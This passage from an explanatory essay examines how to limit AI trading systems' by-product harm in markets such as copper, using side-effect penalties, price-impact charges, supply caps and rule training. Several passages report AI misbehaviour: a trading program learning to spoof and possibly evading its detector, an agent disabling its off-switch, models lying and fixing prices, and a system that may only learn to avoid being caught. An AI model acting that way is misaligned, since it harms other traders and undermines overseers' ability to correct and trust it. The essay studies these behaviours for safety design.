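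Turning off all AI trading could do more damage. Suppose a bank has just promised a carmaker copper at a fixed price and its program is about to buy a matching contract. If the program stops between the two trades, the bank is exposed to any rise in the copper price. Many firms would be in this position at once, and few people would be willing to trade with them, since algorithms already supply most standing offers to buy and sell. The problem gets worse as more firms rely on agents. Seers (2026) cites a survey in which 52 per cent of finance firms said they already used agentic AI in some form.

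The nickel case partly supports this argument and partly contradicts it. Stopping the whole nickel market for eight days prevented a wave of defaults and gave Tsingshan's banks time to arrange support. But only one metal was involved, the exchange also had to cancel a morning's trades, and people at the banks and the exchange understood the problem well enough to negotiate a way out. Brunnermeier worries about a future market in which people would not understand the problem that well. The paper presents this as an extreme scenario that regulators should prepare for, and offers no evidence that it is likely.

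### A separate market for people

Brunnermeier's main proposal is to divide markets into two separate venues, one for fast trading dominated by AI and one for slow, simple orders. If the AI venue failed, people could keep trading in the other, and regulators could let essential business move there. A kill switch would be more credible because using it would not stop all trading. The slower venue would also preserve human trading skills.

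But this protection leaves each venue with fewer buyers and sellers, which makes trading more expensive and leaves fewer people to share risks. Brunnermeier gives no figures, but suppose the market of 100 million units splits into two equal halves with no trade between them. An order for one million units then raises the price by 20 cents instead of 10. A carmaker that buys those units in small steps pays $100,000 more than they would have cost at the original price, instead of $50,000 more.

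Smaller markets are also easier to manipulate. If a contract on 20 million units depended on the price in only one half of the market, the largest possible profit from moving that price would double to $40 million. The slower venue would need strict position limits, and someone would have to check that its orders came from people. That would be difficult when many human traders take advice from AI.

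The two venues would also have to be more separate than traders would like. If copper cost $10 in one and $12 in the other, anyone allowed to use both could profit by buying in the first and selling in the second, and these trades would spread a disturbance from one venue to the other. Keeping such traders out would prevent that, but carmakers on one venue could then pay more than their competitors on the other for the same metal. The separation can't be complete for physical goods, because both venues draw on the same mines and warehouses, so copper that an AI system has bought and stored is unavailable to the users of both.

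## Can a system be built to avoid harming other markets?

The law lets a data-centre company buy nearly all the copper it can pay for. Protecting builders and carmakers from such a buyer would therefore depend largely on what the company counts in its purchasing system's score and which orders it lets the system place.

### What happens to the things a score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when an incomplete objective does harm. In its model, people value several things that draw on the same limited resources. An AI system is scored on only some of those things, and it keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

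Their example is a website that chooses which posts to show. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the community's well-being, and they want the sum of the four to be as high as possible. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose no amount can go below zero, and the system's score counts only revenue and quality. The site could then develop like this:

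| | Revenue | Quality | Variety | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Score at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The early results look good because the site started with too little revenue. The system then keeps shifting attention from variety and well-being to revenue, even after the extra revenue is no longer worth the loss.

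Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the system settles at a maximum of its score, everything the score omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If at least one omitted thing can fall far enough, people end up below any given level of welfare, however well off they were at the start.

The proof needs some strong assumptions. It assumes that the system can always turn whatever it takes from something its objective omits into more of something the objective includes. It also assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse. This is true, for example, if each additional amount of anything people value brings less and less benefit relative to the resources it takes. Finally, only the system and its owner act in the model.

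The copper fund doesn't fit the first of these assumptions. Each unit it buys costs more than the last, so it stops at 20 million units, long before builders run out of copper. To buy more, it would need a bigger contract and someone willing to sell it one. NeurIPS's summary of the paper's peer reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), mentions a similar concern about how far the results apply to real settings. The theorem gives a reason to expect a system to sacrifice what its score ignores, but no estimate of how much builders and carmakers would lose.

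One remedy in the paper is to make the system hold everything omitted from its score at the current level, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. On the website, variety and well-being would stay at 5 and 7, the system would move revenue and quality to 3.6 each, and the total would rise from 18 to 19.2.

Another approach is for a person to keep revising the system's score so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the system wastes nothing it takes, does not obstruct the revisions, and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. A monthly review would have been too slow for the nickel market in March 2022, when the price more than doubled overnight.

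Using both remedies together leads to the best possible outcome. At the start, the website's designers want extra revenue most and would mind a small loss of well-being least. If they let the system trade these two against each other while keeping everything else fixed, it moves both to 5 and the total reaches 20.

### Charging a system for side effects

Nobody can list everything a system might affect, so holding it all fixed is difficult. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses a more general approach. A robot that is rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase that is in its way. A penalty for breaking vases would not protect the many other things in the room. The designer could instead penalize any change the task does not need, which is called a side-effect penalty, or limit how much the robot may change overall.

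The designer then has to decide what to compare the world with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the system's score as:

score = reward for the task − β × distance from the baseline

The weight β should be high enough to make a robot walk around a vase, but low enough to let it break eggs for an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines on a learning program in tiny simulated worlds:

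- **The world as it was at the start.** In a sushi restaurant, the program took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it, because an eaten dish counts as a change.
- **The world if the program had never acted.** The program earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put it back to break, as it would have done without the rescue.
- **The world if the program did nothing at this one step.** With this baseline, the program did neither of these things.

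They also compared ways of measuring distance. The simplest checks whether the program could still get back to the baseline, but it gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their own measure, relative reachability, is the average reduction in the program's ability to reach each possible situation. Pushing a box into a corner rules out more situations than pushing it sideways, so it gets a larger penalty. The exact calculation covers every pair of situations, so it is impractical in anything much larger than these test worlds.

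Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced situations with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the system a set of extra goals that it never pursues, and charges it for changing how well it could achieve them:

penalty = λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Here Qᵢ is the total reward the system could expect on extra goal i after taking the action, or after doing nothing for one step, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose two extra goals are each worth 10 if the system does nothing, and pushing a crate into a corner reduces the value of one to 4. The penalty is λ × 6 ÷ 20, or about 0.2 if λ is 0.67. If the system gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, a slightly longer route that leaves the crate free gives a better score.

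Turner and colleagues penalized a system for changing how well it could achieve a set of extra goals. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, because a system that can achieve more after disabling its off-switch has become harder to correct. Surprisingly, the extra goals could be picked at random. As few as five were enough to prevent side effects in a small test world, although none of them described the harm to avoid. The basic version still disabled its off-switch because it compared outcomes only one step ahead.

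*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended this work to much larger simulated worlds. With a single random goal, the program completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, though it performed modestly worse.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the method to language-model agents. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score each proposed action, and the penalty grows with the difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious default. The weight on the penalty rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a safe one. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, this kept the rate of harm close to a target the user chose. But the method depends on someone noticing each harmful outcome, and a harm such as a slight rise in the price of copper is difficult to notice.

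### What counts as a side effect in a market?

All of these baselines have weaknesses when applied to prices. If the baseline is the copper price on the day the system starts work, the system behaves like the program in the sushi restaurant. When a new mine opens and copper becomes cheaper, the system has a reason to buy copper to push the price back up.

If the baseline is the price without the system's trades, someone has to estimate it. The best estimate of ethanol's effect on food prices, made years afterwards, still ranged from 14 to 35 per cent. Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if the driver did nothing, so a penalty measured from that baseline would allow almost anything. Similarly, a bank's program that has promised copper to a carmaker would cause harm if it stopped buying.

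Relative reachability and attainable utility also measure what the system itself can still do. A rich fund can pursue nearly any goal as easily with copper at $12 as at $10, so its penalty could be tiny even if copper users lose $190 million. If that loss fell evenly on 50 million households, each would lose less than $4. Leaving such small effects out of the penalty would exclude the entire loss, but including every small effect would penalize every trade, since every trade moves a price a little.

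Amodei and colleagues describe side effects as a stand-in for what matters, harm to other people. A designer could try to count that harm directly. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) does this by adding outsiders' losses and gains to an objective, with one weight for losses and another for gains. In the market of 100 million units, the choice of weights makes a very large difference.

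If the score counts everyone's gains and losses equally, the fund buys nothing, because every dollar its contract earns is a dollar the contract's seller loses. But the data centre, whose project makes each unit worth $14, buys 40 million units instead of 20 million. It no longer limits its purchases to keep the price down, because whatever it pays is a gain to the mines. The price rises to $14, and the users' loss grows from $190 million to $360 million.

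If the score instead counts users' losses in full and ignores the sellers' gains, the data centre buys nothing unless each unit is worth more than $20 to it. A compromise is to subtract 20 cents for each dollar that users lose, which is just enough to stop the fund and cuts the data centre's purchase to 10.5 million units. No calculation can settle how much a builder's dollar should count against a mine owner's, so the designer or a regulator has to decide.

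### A charge on price impact

A simpler design charges the system for its own trades and does not try to trace who loses. Unlike the charge on AI capacity in Pinter's model, this one depends on what the system buys, and it can exist only in the score, with nobody paying it in cash. If the charge is t per unit bought, the fund's profit formula becomes:

score = bDkx − kx²/2 − tx

Each further unit is now worth buying only if it brings in an extra t, so the most profitable purchase falls from bD to bD − t/k. In the usual example, the contract covers 20 million units and each million units bought raises the price by 10 cents. A charge of 50 cents a unit cuts the purchase by 5 million units, to 15 million, and the price rises to $11.50 instead of $12. A charge of $2 a unit cuts the purchase to zero.

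A flat charge per unit reduces purchases least in the markets where buying raises the price most. If each million units raised the price by 20 cents, a charge of 50 cents per unit would cut the purchase by only 2.5 million units. The designer can correct this by charging for the price rise instead of the units. With a charge of $5 million for every dollar the purchase adds to the price, the most profitable purchase is always 5 million units smaller than it would be without the charge, however much each unit raises the price.

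The system then needs a reasonable estimate of how far its own trades move the price. *Deep Learning to Trade* tested whether trading programs could learn to adjust for their own effect on prices. The programs behaved broadly like an ideal trader who knew how the market worked, but fell short when many of them traded together. The charge would therefore be least reliable in markets with many other learning systems.

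A charge set for the smaller contract also no longer works if the contract doubles. The fund would buy 20 million units even at $2 a unit. Stopping it would take a charge of $4, and the data centre would buy nothing at that charge either.

### A cap on the share of supply

A hard cap limits the system's purchases regardless of the size of the contract. If the system may buy no more than five per cent of the market, or 5 million units, it buys exactly that much and the price rises to $10.50. The fund still makes $8.75 million, instead of $20 million without the cap, but users lose only about $49 million. The software that sends the orders can reject any that exceed the cap, so the cap works whatever the system has learned. Unlike an exchange's position limit, the cap can also cover metal in a warehouse.

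Krakovna and colleagues point out that fixed limits work well when designers know exactly what a system must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general defence against side effects. Taking most of an input's supply is fairly well defined. But the cap does not account for need, and it cuts the data centre's purchase from 20 million units to 5 million.

The cap has to cover all copies of a system under one controller, because ten copies that each took five per cent would take half the supply. It also has to be measured against the right market. The warehouses in Detroit released about 3,000 tonnes of aluminium a working day, or roughly 1.5 per cent of world use, so a buyer limited to five per cent of the world's supply could have taken all of it. A cap on purchases would not have affected the warehouse company either, because it lengthened the queue by paying other owners to store their metal.

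### Training on market rules

In the 2024 speech, Hall suggested teaching trading systems the rules that human traders must follow. Anthropic had shown in 2022 that a language model could learn to criticise and revise its own answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution. Hall proposed that regulators or exchanges could require a trading system's constitution to include their rule books, with each firm adapting the rules to its own model.

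If this worked perfectly, it would separate the two copper buyers better than a charge or a cap. The fund would buy nothing, and the data centre would buy as much as before. These are the best purchases under each design, in millions of units, if the fund can resell at $10:

| Design | Fund, contract on 20 million | Fund, contract on 40 million | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20 | 40 | 20 |
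| Subtracts 20% of users' losses | 0 | 22.2 | 10.5 |
| Charge of $2 a unit | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Cap at 5% of the market | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Market rules, perfectly learned | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The last row also shows the limit of rule training. The data centre's purchase is legal, so users still lose $190 million.

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested a version of rule training in a simulated stock market with about a thousand other traders. A Q-learning program that could place and cancel orders, and was scored on profit, learned to spoof without any encouragement. Byrd then trained a separate neural network to recognise spoofing from a trader's last 20 actions, and used it to guide the program. In one version, the program's reward for a profitable trade shrank as the detector became more certain:

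guided reward = profit × (1 − detector's certainty)

If the detector were 90 per cent certain, the copper fund's system would count the $20 million plan as worth only $2 million. The most profitable purchase would still be 20 million units, because cutting the profit by the same proportion at every size does not change which size earns the most. But the system would choose any honest trade that earned more than $2 million instead.

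Another version of the guidance made suspicious actions less likely at the moment of choice. The table gives average results per simulated day:

| Program | Detector's average certainty | Profit | Result for most traders who watch the order book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot cancel orders | 0% | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Free to spoof | 76% | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Guided by reward | 7% | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
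| Guided at each choice | 4% | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the guided programs stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the last column gives some reason for doubt. The guided programs earned about 50 times as much as the program that could not spoof, and the traders whom spoofing hurts lost nearly 50 times as much. The guided programs may have found a milder form of spoofing that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can only prevent what the detector recognises. This detector was trained on examples of a single hand-written spoofing strategy. A detector trained on past manipulation could similarly miss a new link between copper and carmakers' shares.

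Hall raised two further difficulties. Neural networks can forget old lessons as they learn new ones, so firms would have to keep reinforcing the rules. Firms would also need to test whether a system values compliance itself or has only learned to avoid being caught, because in the second case it would start manipulating again wherever supervision was weak.

### Are today's models already restrained?

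The copper fund's system optimises only for its score, but current general-purpose models are built differently. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how developers make them. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then train it to give answers that people rate highly, or that fit a set of written principles, and they may add hidden instructions and filters. An instruction to make money is therefore only one influence on what the model does. Such a model may identify a plan to corner copper as market abuse and refuse to carry it out.

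This training does not guarantee restraint. Hadfield and Koh compare it to a contract that cannot cover every situation, and conclude that nobody can be sure what these systems are optimising. Models with this kind of training have still lied and fixed prices when told to maximise the balance of a simulated business. Later training can also have unexpected effects. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure computer code then suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. A firm that trained a model further on trading profits might unintentionally weaken the model's earlier restraint.

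Ordinary good behaviour would also do little to prevent by-product harm. Buying copper for a data centre is a legitimate job, and neither a model's principles nor its employer would give it much reason to refuse an order because the purchase would raise the price of copper for builders.

Owners have a financial reason to leave out charges and caps. The five per cent cap costs the fund $11.25 million, which a rival without a cap would keep. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments may need to require special training and a licence before AI agents can work in fields such as finance, much as they license some human professions. That would apply the same restraint to competing funds. A licence for finance alone would not cover the data centre's purchasing system, which can order copper without making a financial trade.
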